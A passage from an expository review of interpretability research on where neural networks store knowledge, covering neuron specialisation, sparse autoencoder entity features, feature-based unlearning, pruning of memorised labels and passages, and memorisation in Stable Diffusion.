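where both accuracies on top are those after silencing. If a model starts at 80% and falls to 70% on unrelated questions and 54% on the topic, its specialisation is 0.16 / 0.80 = 0.2. The researchers averaged this over five trials that silenced 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of the neurons.

Across 20 open models, specialisation had a correlation of 0.92 with accuracy on the questions. In the Qwen1.5 family, specialisation rose from 0.019 in the model with 0.5 billion parameters to 0.184 in the one with 14 billion. It was higher for popular topics than for obscure ones in the two models tested, and it appeared late in the training of OLMo-2-7B, after accuracy had begun to rise.

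The correlation is partly a result of how specialisation is measured. If a model already performs poorly on a topic, silencing neurons can't reduce its performance much, so its measured specialisation has to be low. The researchers also chose the neurons using the same questions they used to measure the damage, so some of those neurons may be specific to the questions rather than the topic.

To test whether specialisation itself improves recall, Hong and colleagues trained Qwen2-7B further on texts about ten popular topics. Accuracy rose from 72% to 77% when they updated only a small set of the neurons most active on a topic. It rose to 73% when they updated all MLP neurons and fell to 71% when they updated an equally small random set. Specialisation rose only from 0.124 to 0.133 in the most successful version. The support for a causal link is modest because the test covered only ten topics,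 with large variation between them.

Even the strongest results here are far from one neuron per topic. In Qwen2-7B, 10% of the neurons after the first five layers is more than 40,000 neurons, and the gap between questions on the topic and unrelated questions typically peaked when the researchers silenced about 20%. Better models may separate topics more cleanly, but at this scale each topic depends on many neurons that it shares with other topics.

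## Sparse autoencoder features for single entities

A model can spread its information about a person or place over many shared neurons and may still have a separate direction for that person or place, as the distributed toy layer did for Ireland. In a trained model, researchers have to find these directions, and since 2023 their main tool has been the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary.

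### How a sparse autoencoder works

The first half of the autoencoder, the encoder, takes an activation vector x from the model and computes how active each feature i is:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ).

The second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild x from these activations:

x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ.

The vectors dᵢ are the dictionary, and bᵢ and c are learned constants. The formulas have the same form as those of an MLP layer, with wᵢ as the key and dᵢ as the value. But the autoencoder is trained to reproduce its own input, and it usually has many times more features than x has dimensions.

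With so many features there are countless ways to rebuild x, so training also rewards using few of them. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, minimise

loss = average of ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖.

The first term is the reconstruction error, the second is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets the balance between them. The penalty includes the length of dᵢ because training could otherwise reduce it by shrinking the activations and lengthening the dictionary vectors, without making the activations sparser.

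The penalty also lowers the activations of features that should be active, a side effect called shrinkage. Top-k autoencoders avoid this by dropping the penalty. Instead, they keep the k largest activations for each input and set the rest to zero, so a simple input gets as many features as a complicated one.

### One entity across three neurons

Suppose a layer has three neurons and has to represent four countries. As in the earlier toy layer, activations may be negative.

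| Country | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Ireland feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| France | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Japan | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Peru | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Every neuron responds to every country, so none is selective. The Ireland feature has the encoder vector (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) and the dictionary vector (1, 1, 1). For Ireland it computes ⅓ + ⅓ + ⅓ = 1. For every other country it computes −⅓, which ReLU turns into 0. The feature is dedicated to Ireland even though it weights all three neurons equally.

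The sparsity penalty explains why training would find the Ireland feature. Reconstructing (1, 1, 1) from that feature incurs a penalty of λ times the vector's length, or about 1.73λ. An autoencoder that used the three neurons themselves as features would need all three, for a penalty of 3λ.

As before, silencing one neuron weakens the signal for every country, while subtracting the Ireland feature removes only Ireland's. But when there are more countries than neurons, the subtraction is this precise only if the countries appear one at a time. If Ireland and France appear together, the activations add up to (2, 0, 0), and both features have a value of ⅔ instead of 1.

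### People and places in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained three autoencoders on activations from Claude 3 Sonnet, the company's medium-sized model at the time. The activations came from halfway through the model, in the residual stream, which is the running sum to which every block adds its output. The autoencoders had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. In each, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and these explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

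Many features responded to a single person or place, including Albert Einstein, Rosalind Franklin, Rwanda and Iceland. The best-known one responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Its strongest activations were almost all on references to the bridge, while weaker ones included references to other bridges and tourist sights. It was the most active feature on the opening sentence of Wikipedia's article about the bridge in each of several languages. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. When the feature was held at ten times its highest normal activation, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

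Most of these features do not closely match any single neuron. For 82% of a random sample of features, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature. The model also represents the bridge with more than one feature. On the word "Bridge" in its name, the five most active features also included one for the word "bridge" in various languages and one for landmarks in general.

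A feature for a person also differs from a feature for a fact about that person. Templeton and colleagues asked the model for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, then switched off features one at a time. The five with the largest effect on the answer, "Sacramento", represented Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. When they asked for his team's biggest rival instead, the Bryant and Lakers features again mattered most, but the California and Los Angeles features had little effect. The Bryant feature therefore behaves like an access point to facts about him, like the entity cells in Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers call the example somewhat cherry-picked, and in other prompts the important features were less informative.

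### How common an entity has to be

Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of them. To find out which concepts get a feature, Templeton and colleagues tested 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. For each concept, they took the five features most active on its name and had a Claude model describe what activated them. A person then judged whether any description singled out the concept.

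Common concepts nearly always had a feature, and rare ones seldom did. The chance that a concept had a feature reached 50% at a frequency slightly below 1/N, where N is the number of live features. A feature is live if it is active at least once in a sample of ten million tokens, and 65% of the features in the largest dictionary were not. When the researchers multiplied each concept's frequency by N, the three dictionaries' curves of this chance against frequency nearly coincided.

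Consider a village whose name appears once in every 100 million tokens of training text.

| Dictionary | Live features | Frequency for an even chance | The village is too rare by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1.0 million | 1 in 1.0 million | about 100 |
| 4 million | 2.7 million | 1 in 2.7 million | about 37 |
| 34 million | 12 million | 1 in 12 million | about 8 |

To have a 50% chance of containing a feature for the village, the dictionary would need about 100 million live features, or some 290 million in total if 65% were again dead. A concept must also appear in the training text often enough for the autoencoder to learn it. If the training text grows in proportion to the dictionary, training would take about 70 times as much computation.

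A model may have information about a village even if the autoencoder has no feature for it. Templeton and colleagues point out that features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together be enough to identify New York City. The autoencoder alone could also explain the missing feature, since a concept that almost never appears contributes very little to the reconstruction error.

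An experiment with artificial data shows that sparse autoencoders can miss rare features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated activations in 100 dimensions from 3,200 known features, some active once in 16 inputs and others once in about 300,000. All four types of autoencoder they tested explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features. The fourth, a top-k autoencoder, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent. Every feature had its own direction in this data, so a missing dictionary entry for a rare entity is weak evidence about how the model represents it.

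### Features that change with the dictionary

A more serious objection is that dedicated features may also be artifacts of the sparse autoencoder. In three autoencoders of different sizes trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, a single San Francisco feature in the smallest corresponded to two features in the middle one and eleven in the largest. Because of this effect, called feature splitting, the number of San Francisco features depends on how many features the researchers set the autoencoder to learn.

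A larger dictionary can also merge features that the network represents separately. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Six features are enough, with two active for a blue square. An autoencoder with nine features can instead give each combination its own feature. If the colour and shape directions have length one and are at right angles, the sparsity penalty for a blue square is 2λ with two separate features but only about 1.41λ with a combined one. The penalty thus favours a "blue square" feature even if the network never uses one.

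A feature for Einstein could also be a combination of more general features. Leask and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 49,152 features on GPT-2, then trained a second one on the first one's dictionary vectors. The second had 2,304 features and used about four to rebuild each vector. It broke the Einstein feature down into science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Such breakdowns were usually meaningful. Given one, a language model picked the right original feature out of five 73% of the time.

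But this second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variance in the dictionary vectors. "Famous German scientist" also describes Max Planck, so if the model can distinguish the two, it must represent something more specific, possibly in the unexplained variance. Larger dictionaries also contain features that are not recombinations of old ones. When Leask and colleagues enlarged a GPT-2 dictionary from 768 to 1,536 features, 657 features in the larger dictionary had no close counterpart in the smaller one, and adding such features to the smaller dictionary generally improved its reconstructions.

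Even dictionaries of the same size contain different features. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. When both had 131,000 features and were trained on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features in one had a close match in the other. Many of the unmatched features were still easy to interpret, so a single dictionary leaves out meaningful features that another run would find. Autoencoders trained with a sparsity penalty, the older kind, learned more consistent features across runs than top-k autoencoders.

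Using features to check what a model has stored raises two further problems. The first is absorption, where a specific feature replaces a general one on some inputs. A feature for words starting with L may not activate on "lion" because the lion feature already represents the first letter, and a feature for Irish cities might not activate on Dublin for the same reason. The second is that features don't explain all of a model's activations. In Claude 3 Sonnet, they leave up to 35% of the variance unexplained, and what that part contains is unknown.

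The researchers who raise these objections mostly still use autoencoders. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing whichever suits the task, and Paulo and Belrose regard the features as a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a list of the model's true parts. This approach is reasonable for finding a direction that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, because researchers can test that direction on the model itself. Templeton and colleagues worked out what their features meant from the text that activated them, and amplifying the features had effects that fitted those meanings. The approach does not help with counting how many entities have dedicated features, because the count changes with the dictionary.

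### How plain neurons compare

Autoencoders are worth these problems only if their features are a better unit of analysis than ordinary neurons. Templeton and colleagues found that randomly chosen features were easier to interpret than randomly chosen neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* compares how many features and how many neurons are needed to explain a behaviour, and finds no advantage for features.

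The main test was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The athlete that the managers", for example, the model should prefer "like" to "likes". The researchers ranked units by attribution on 300 pairs of sentences, left the top-ranked ones unchanged and fixed the rest at their average activations. On 40 new pairs, they measured how much of the model's preference for the right verb remained. They also tried fixing only the top-ranked units, which should destroy the preference if those include all the units it depends on.

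Earlier comparisons put neurons at a disadvantage in two ways. First, they used the MLP layer's output, which mixes the contributions of all its neurons. Using the neurons' own activations reduced the number of units needed by a factor of about 100. Second, they used integrated gradients, the usual attribution method, which gave noisy rankings. The researchers replaced it with RelP, which treats the model's non-linear steps as linear around the given input and needs one gradient calculation instead of ten. With both changes, about 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons passed both tests almost perfectly, and neurons did as well as autoencoder features from the same layers. Neurons also compared well with features in two Gemma 2 models, where a dictionary four times as large made little difference.

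This weakens the claim that neurons are the wrong unit, because neurons are part of the model, don't change with a random seed, and leave no unexplained remainder. But the test concerns a grammar rule that applies to every noun, so it provides little evidence about whether 200 neurons would be enough for one person or one fact. A short list of neurons for a task is also compatible with distributed storage, since each neuron may serve many other tasks.

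In another of the study's experiments, the researchers used 50 questions such as the one about the state containing Dallas. They varied the activation of a single neuron in layer 23, the one with the strongest effect among those promoting capitals. In most cases, this changed the model's top answer from the capital to the state. The neuron therefore serves the relation "capital of" for many states rather than a single fact about any of them.

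They also asked for the opposites of six words in nine languages. Hundreds of neurons distinguished the language of the prompt very well, and some were active for only one language. Yet no single neuron controlled the output language, so control is distributed among these neurons despite their selectivity.

### Changing what a model knows through its features

If a feature holds a piece of knowledge, switching it off should remove that knowledge. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, tested this on two small Gemma models with multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. To exclude lucky guesses, they used only questions that a model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the options. In the older model, this left 172 of 1,273 questions.

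One feature in that model responded to text about natural selection and adaptation. Setting the feature to zero had no noticeable effect on a question about antibiotic resistance in bats, and the model still gave the right answer a probability above 0.99. Setting it to −5 also had little effect. At around −20, the model gave one particular wrong answer a probability above 0.99, and accuracy on unrelated subjects did not fall. The intervention worked for 19 of the 24 orders of the answer choices.

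Setting the feature to zero did not stop the model from giving the answer, so the feature was not necessary and the knowledge must also have reached the output by other routes. Setting it to a large negative value, like reversing the Obama neuron in Qwen2.5-7B, can override what those routes supply.

To cover more questions, Farrell and colleagues chose features that were often active on hazardous biology text and rarely on Wikipedia text, and set 10, 20 or 50 of them to negative values. They compared this method with RMU, which retrains some of a model's weights to disrupt its activations on hazardous text. The two methods could remove similar numbers of correct answers in the newer model. The feature method lowered accuracy more on unrelated multiple-choice questions, on subjects such as history and geography, but did less damage to the prediction of ordinary web text.

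To test whether the features' directions mattered, the researchers kept the original features as detectors but, whenever one was active, pushed along the direction of a randomly chosen feature instead. This worked much less well in the newer model but just as well in the older one, where the features may therefore only have been detecting biology questions and triggering a general disruption. The intervention left both models' weights unchanged, so anyone who has the weights can run the models without it. Later papers, including *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) and *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (2026), develop the approach further.

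Editing is a more precise test than unlearning because it should change one fact about an entity and preserve the rest. One goal in the RAVEL benchmark is to make a model place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French. A trained mask selects which feature activations to copy from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The score averages the success rates for changing the intended attribute and preserving the others. Korznikov and colleagues found that ordinary autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B scored about 0.73. This is good evidence that different facts about a city can be changed separately in the activations, but the mask may select many features at once.

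These scores are weaker evidence that the features are the model's own units. Korznikov and colleagues also trained autoencoders whose dictionary vectors had to stay close to random starting directions, and these scored just as well. They conclude that such tests cannot establish that features are meaningful, though they do not reject autoencoders altogether. But their restriction was fairly loose. Each vector could turn by up to 37 degrees, enough to reach an overlap of 0.6 with a useful direction, compared with about 0.02 by chance. With completely fixed random vectors, the score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, so learning the directions helps.

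Measurement noise is unlikely to explain the tie. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) scored the same autoencoder five times, and RAVEL's overall score barely changed. Two other tests that switch features off did much worse, and at some settings their scores fell as the autoencoder trained. A stable score can still measure the wrong thing, and Chanin could not check RAVEL against known features because RAVEL needs a real language model, whose true features nobody knows.

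### Dedicated or distributed?

Whether an entity feature counts as dedicated depends on the basis, the set of directions used to describe the activations. The Golden Gate Bridge feature is close to dedicated in the basis of the autoencoder's dictionary. A typical feature is distributed in the neuron basis, since most features have no closely matching neuron. The same activations can fit both descriptions, as they do for Ireland in the three-neuron example. The neuron basis is more objective because the model's architecture fixes it, whereas the dictionary depends on the size and penalty chosen for the autoencoder's training run.

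A sparse autoencoder feature for a single entity does not show where the model stores facts about that entity. An autoencoder on the residual stream analyses what the model has already retrieved, and the stream combines the output of every earlier layer. The Kobe Bryant feature shows that the model has recognised the player, but the link from Bryant to the Lakers could be in any of the weights that write to the stream or read from it. Finding that link would require changing those weights and checking which facts change.

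## Pruning mislabelled images and memorised text

Pruning, which permanently sets chosen weights or neurons to zero, is a direct way to look for the weights that store an association. Researchers have pruned image generators to stop them reproducing training pictures, but most of the evidence on storage comes from image classifiers trained on some wrong labels and from language models that reproduce memorised passages. Wrong labels are useful because a network can learn them only by memorising them.

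### Random labels and selective units

In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) trained image classifiers on data with some or all of the labels shuffled. They then switched off increasing numbers of randomly chosen units and measured accuracy on the training images. (In most of these networks a unit is a channel, a detector that the network applies at every position in the image.) Networks that had memorised shuffled labels lost accuracy faster than networks trained on true labels. The researchers suggest that memorising uses more of a network's capacity, so a randomly chosen unit is more likely to matter.

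This result alone does not show whether storage is dedicated or distributed. If each label depended on a single unit, removing 10% of the units would erase about 10% of the labels. If each label required all five of its units, the same pruning would erase about 41%, whether or not those units were also used for other images.

Dropout, a training technique that switches off random units at every step, did not remove the difference between networks trained on true labels and those trained on random labels. With dropout, both kinds tolerated losing units up to the share switched off during training, but beyond that point the networks with random labels failed much sooner. Morcos and colleagues note that a network could tolerate losses up to that share by making just enough copies of what it has memorised.

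They also tested whether units that respond mainly to one class, such as trucks, are especially important. Their measure was

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is the unit's average activation on its favourite class and μ_rest its average on all the others. A unit that averages 3 on trucks and 1 on everything else scores 0.5. The correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095 in a small network for handwritten digits. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, it was −0.428, mostly because of the early layers.

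*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) replied that overall accuracy hides the effect of removing a unit. Removing one unit often damages accuracy on a few classes while barely changing the average, and it damages those classes more than removing a random direction does. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) suggests that studies may disagree because they remove units one at a time, which lets other units make up for the loss. A class also covers thousands of images, so a unit's importance for recognising trucks reveals little about how the network stores one wrong label.

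### How many neurons it takes to flip one image

Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, studied single images. They gave 10% of the training images a random wrong label and first tested the common belief that networks memorise in their last layers. Three experiments counted against it:

- They measured how strongly the images pushed on each layer's weights during training. The mislabelled 10% pushed about as hard as the other 90%, mostly in the opposite direction, and no layer stood out.
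- They rewound one layer at a time to its weights from earlier in training. Rewinding the last layers had little effect on the wrong labels, even when the earlier weights came from a time when the network knew fewer than 20% of them.
- They reset one layer to its initial weights and retrained it on correctly labelled images only, leaving the rest of the network unchanged. For most layers, the network went back to giving nearly all the wrong labels, although the retrained layer had never seen them.

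The retraining experiment is the most convincing because, if the wrong labels return, it shows that the other layers already contained enough information to produce them. If the wrong labels do not return, the result is inconclusive, because the layer may have stored them or retraining may have led to a different solution.

The team then counted how many neurons they had to zero to change the network's prediction for an image. They also counted whole channels as neurons. For each of 1,000 mislabelled and 1,000 correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images, they repeatedly zeroed the neuron that seemed to matter most for that image and least for a random batch of others. Changing the prediction took an average of 5.1 neurons for a mislabelled image and 15.7 for a correctly labelled one. More than 90% of the mislabelled images needed fewer than ten. Removing their neurons also did less damage to predictions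 on the rest of the training set. The neurons were scattered over several layers.

Maini and colleagues conclude that memorisation is confined to a small number of neurons, but their experiment shows only that a few neurons are necessary for the wrong label, not that they store all of it. Removing a few neurons can also change the prediction because the wrong label wins by a narrow margin. Suppose a photo of a cat has the memorised label "truck". General features give "cat" a score of 6, and 20 neurons each add 0.35 to "truck", for a total of 7. Removing three of the 20 lowers "truck" to 5.95, so the prediction changes, although 17 of the neurons that store the label remain. A correctly labelled cat photo has no such competing label, so more neurons must be removed to change its prediction.

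### Example-tied dropout

Maini and colleagues also tried to decide in advance where a network would store memorised examples. Their method, example-tied dropout, keeps a fixed share of each layer's neurons active throughout training. It also assigns each training image a small subset of the remaining neurons, which are active only when the network trains on an image assigned to them. The network can learn general patterns in the always-active neurons, which are trained on every image, and store the quirks of a single image in that image's subset. After training, the researchers switch off all the image-specific neurons.

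| Dataset | Wrong labels recalled | Accuracy on correctly labelled training images | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photos) | 99.3% → 3.1% | 99.9% → 90.8% | 79.3% → 82.7% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100% → 0.1% | 100% → 99.2% | 99.0% → 99.3% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 99.6% → 1.4% | 99.9% → 95.8% | 89.5% → 89.6% |

Most of the correctly labelled images that the networks lost were ambiguous, unusual or mislabelled in the original data, so the networks had probably memorised those too. Ordinary dropout gave no such separation, and the network still recalled 99.5% of the wrong labels.

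A layer has far fewer neurons than the dataset has images, so many images share each image-specific neuron. These neurons are therefore dedicated to memorisation in general rather than to one image. The method also shows only where a network can memorise when training steers it there, which ordinary training does not do. Memorization Sinks, a later method, applies a similar idea to language models.

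### Planting a passage and deleting a learned one

Nobody knows in advance which neurons in a language model store a passage, so it is hard to tell whether a localisation method has found the right ones. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, addressed this with two benchmarks.

The first test, INJ, used 156 definitions that the models had not seen, all of things that became known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus. For each definition, the researchers chose 0.1% or 1% of a model's MLP neurons at random and trained only those neurons' value vectors until the model could recite the definition. They then scored each method by the share of these neurons it identified. One weakness of the test is that some of the trained neurons may contribute nothing to the recitation.

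The other benchmark, DEL, uses passages that two Pythia models memorised in ordinary training, 505 for each model. The prompt is the first 32 tokens, and the score is the share of the next 48 tokens that the model predicts correctly when given the correct text before each one. The researchers zero the neurons that a method selects for one passage, then measure how much the score drops on that passage and on the others.

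The best methods came from pruning. Slimming, the simpler one, multiplies each neuron's activation by an adjustable number, its mask value. It leaves the model's weights alone and adjusts only the mask, to minimise

loss on the passage + λ × (sum of the mask values' sizes).

The penalty pushes mask values towards zero, so only neurons that help with the passage keep high ones. But many values end up between 0 and 1, whereas the final test either keeps a neuron or removes it. Hard Concrete reduces this mismatch by making each neuron's mask a random gate,

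gate = σ((log(u / (1 − u)) + log m) / β),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, u is a fresh random number between 0 and 1, and m is the quantity that training adjusts. When β is small, nearly every gate is close to 0 or 1. With m = 4, for example, the gate is open when u is above 0.2, or 80% of the time. Because the formula is smooth, gradient descent can still adjust m, and a further step lets gates close completely. The final score is m / (1 + m), and the highest-scoring neurons in each layer are the method's answer.

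The table gives results for Pythia-6.9B when each method selects 0.5% of the neurons. The two right-hand columns show how many percentage points accuracy fell from a starting level near 100%.

| Method | Planted neurons found | Fall on the target passage | Fall on other memorised passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 82% | 57.7 | 14.7 |
| Slimming | 71% | 48.7 | 11.3 |
| Size of activation | 60% | 26.8 | 8.1 |
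| Integrated gradients | 40% | 32.3 | 4.9 |
| Random choice | 0.5% | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Integrated gradients, the technique behind knowledge neurons, missed most of the planted neurons but did the least damage to other passages. The pruning methods probably do better on the target passage because they choose neurons jointly. Chang and colleagues also tested zeroing neurons one at a time in the smaller models, but the results did not reliably predict the effect of removing many together.

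The damage to other passages is evidence of shared storage, though the researchers' choice to select 0.5% of neurons per passage makes some overlap inevitable. In Pythia-6.9B, 0.5% is about 2,500 neurons, so 500 passages require some 1.3 million selections from only about half a million MLP neurons. At 0.1%, or roughly 500 neurons per passage, the selections could in principle be separate. Removing the neurons Hard Concrete selected at that level lowered the target's score by 29.2 points and the other passages' by 3.8, compared with 0.1 for random neurons, which indicates that the method still picked neurons other passages relied on.

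When deleting one memorised passage from GPT-2 XL damaged others, those others were often related to it. Deleting one postal address damaged other addresses, and deleting a poem could damage lines from Shakespeare or the Bible. Chang and colleagues leave open whether the method fails to tell related passages apart or the model really uses the same neurons for them. Removing neurons across 47 layers erased a passage more effectively than removing the same number from any single layer, except one near the bottom where removal damaged every passage.

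### Separating memorised text by curvature

All these methods search for neurons, but a memorised passage might be stored in directions in the weights that span multiple neurons. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) looked for such directions without targeting any particular passage.

The curvature of the loss measures how sharply a model's error rises when the weights move in a given direction. For a single memorised example it tends to be high, because a small change to the weights spoils the exact match. But the average over many examples is low for directions that serve only a few of them. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 1 for each of 1,000 examples, and another has a curvature of 100 for one memorised example and 0 for the rest. The averages are 1 and 0.1. Removing the directions with the lowest average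 curvature should therefore mainly remove what the model has memorised.

To estimate the average curvature of a weight matrix W, the team used an approximation called K-FAC. It needs the main directions vⱼ of the layer's inputs, the main directions uᵢ of the gradients at its outputs, and the average squared strength of each, μⱼ and λᵢ. The matrix can then be written as

W = Σᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ uᵢ vⱼᵀ,

where the piece for uᵢ and vⱼ has a curvature of about λᵢμⱼ. The researchers kept the pieces with the highest curvature until these made up 60% of the total, and set the rest to zero. They did this to two of the three MLP matrices in each of three late layers of the language model OLMo-2 7B.

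They compared the result with two other methods. BalancedSubnet learns a mask over individual weights from a list of passages to forget. A simpler edit removes the weakest components of each matrix (those with the smallest singular values) without measuring curvature.

| Model | Training passages recited exactly | Historical quotes recited exactly | Perplexity on other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
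| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |
| Curvature edit | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| Smallest singular values removed | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |

None of the methods used the quotes for training or tuning. BalancedSubnet's mask transferred poorly to them, so the weights it targeted were probably specific to the passages on its list. The two edits that needed no list also removed most of the quotes. The curvature edit had little advantage over the simpler one on the quotes, though in the 1-billion-parameter version it left 27.7% of them intact, compared with 39.6% for the simpler edit.

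The edit also damaged recall of facts. The model kept 74% to 86% of its original accuracy on questions it had to answer from memory, compared with 93% to 99% when the prompt contained the source text and 95% to 106% on logical reasoning. Arithmetic declined more than factual recall, to 66% to 74% of its original accuracy. Accuracy on common facts, such as a country's largest city, hardly changed, while accuracy on the names of companies' chief executives fell by 78%. This fits capacity theory, which predicts that rare facts get less room of their own, and it suggests that rare facts and recited passages depend on similar directions. This is a problem for unlearning, because a general edit against recitation also removes rare facts that someone may want to keep.

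Merullo and colleagues do not claim to have fully removed the passages. When they shifted the prompt's position within a passage, the edited model's average exact match rose from 6.6 tokens to 13.3.

### Recall can fail while the text remains

An experiment on Pythia models shows most clearly how much the parameters whose removal stops a model from reproducing a text can differ from those that store it. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, estimated how much each parameter had contributed to learning 64 memorised passages. The contributions were spread across the model, with peaks in the lower layers and in the MLPs. Yet zeroing about two in every 100,000 parameters of Pythia-1B, most of them in attention layers, stopped it from reproducing any of the passages, with little effect on other text. In models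 of up to 1 billion parameters, disabling a single attention head was enough.

Eichin and colleagues take this as confirmation that they had located the memories. But a single head that all the passages need is more likely to be part of a shared route to memorised text than a store of the texts themselves. This reading fits better with their finding that learning was strongest in the MLPs. It is also close to their description, elsewhere in the paper, of an early attention head as a shared mechanism for memorisation. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) also reduces recitation by pruning attention heads that are otherwise redundant.

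Testing for exact recitation can also exaggerate how much an edit has removed. Eichin and colleagues count a passage as memorised only if the model gets all of the next 32 tokens right. If an edit lowered the chance of getting each token right to 95%, independently of the others, only 19% of passages would still pass, even though the model would still get nearly all the tokens right.

Editing neurons close to the output can also block recall. Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, rewrite a neuron's value vector, without changing its activation, so that it stops promoting the next word of a memorised passage. On 634 passages that OLMo-7B could reproduce, this worked much better than zeroing the neurons, even with at most five rewrites per passage. At least 84% of the rewrites were in the last eight layers, so they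 may block the words near the output while leaving earlier layers' information about the passage intact.

The edited model still reproduced 14.5% of the passages when it always chose its most likely next token. The researchers recovered 24.5% when they also sampled less likely continuations, for 21 attempts in all. Allowing 20 rewrites cut this to 2%, but damaged 53% of the tested predictions of the same words in other contexts. Hakimi and colleagues state that suppressing a passage does not show that the information is gone.

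### Wrong labels and natural sentences

A wrong label conflicts with what the network has learned about similar images. Merullo and colleagues' edit shows that a network can memorise the wrong label and still retain the general answer. They trained a vision transformer, an image classifier built from transformer blocks, on images of which 10% had random labels. The edit reduced the share of mislabelled images given the memorised label from 81.6% to 3.5% and raised the share given the true label from 10.5% to 66.5%. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. The memorised part seems to act as a correction on top of a working classifier, which makes it comparatively easy to remove.

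A language model can predict many of the words in a natural sentence from grammar and topic, so it needs to memorise only the surprising ones. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) cites work by Huang, Yang and Potts in which certain tokens in the prompt act as triggers. In the lower layers, the trigger tokens' vectors carry information about a few influential words later in the passage, and the model fills in the rest with its general language ability. A passage stored this way has no single location, and deleting the abilities that complete it would make the model worse at ordinary text. Eichin and colleagues found that Pythia learned most of its memorised tokens early in training, while it was learning basic grammar.

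The contrast is one of degree, because the memorised wrong labels in *Reason to Rote* also depended on the model's general computation. Unusual images with correct labels seem harder to localise than mislabelled ones. When Maini and colleagues reset any one layer and retrained it on typical images only, the network again classified all the unusual images correctly. Counts from mislabelled photos, such as the average of 5.1 neurons, are therefore a poor guide to how many neurons a true but rare fact needs.

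## Memorised images in Stable Diffusion

Some image generators have memorised entire training pictures, rather than just a label chosen from a few classes. Researchers have studied this mainly in Stable Diffusion 1.4, a text-to-image model that anyone can download. In 2024, one team stopped it from copying pictures by switching off a few neurons for each, sometimes only one. In 2026, the same team and a new colleague showed that the model could still produce nearly all of these pictures.

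### From caption to picture

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, a network that learns to predict the random noise added to its training images. To generate a picture, it starts from pure noise and removes some of the predicted noise at each step, typically for 50 steps. It works on a compressed image of 16,384 numbers, which a separate decoder turns into pixels.

The caption guides each step. A text encoder turns it into one vector per token, and cross-attention layers use these vectors to pass information from the caption to each part of the image. In each cross-attention layer, a value layer computes the information that comes from each token. The neurons in the 2024 study are the individual outputs of these value layers.

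Stable Diffusion normally produces a different picture from the same caption for each sample of starting noise. If it has memorised a training image, that image's caption produces nearly the same picture every time. Most studies use 500 such captions, which Ryan Webster found in the model's training data. For 112 of them, the model copies the training image almost exactly (verbatim memorisation). For the rest, it copies only part of the image, such as the layout of a product photo, and varies details like the pattern on a phone case (template memorisation).

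### A few neurons per picture

*Finding NeMo* (Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues, 2024) introduced NeMo, a method that searches the value layers in the first half of the network. To check quickly for memorisation, it runs only the first denoising step from ten noise samples. If the network changes all ten in much the same way, the caption is probably steering them towards one picture. The team set the threshold for this similarity using 50,000 ordinary captions.

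NeMo then scores each neuron, as in the search for entity cells, by how many standard deviations its activation on the memorised caption lies from its average on ordinary captions. It first switches off neurons that score more than 5 in either direction. If the similarity is still above the threshold, it lowers this cut-off by 0.25, adds the most active neurons in each layer, and tries again.

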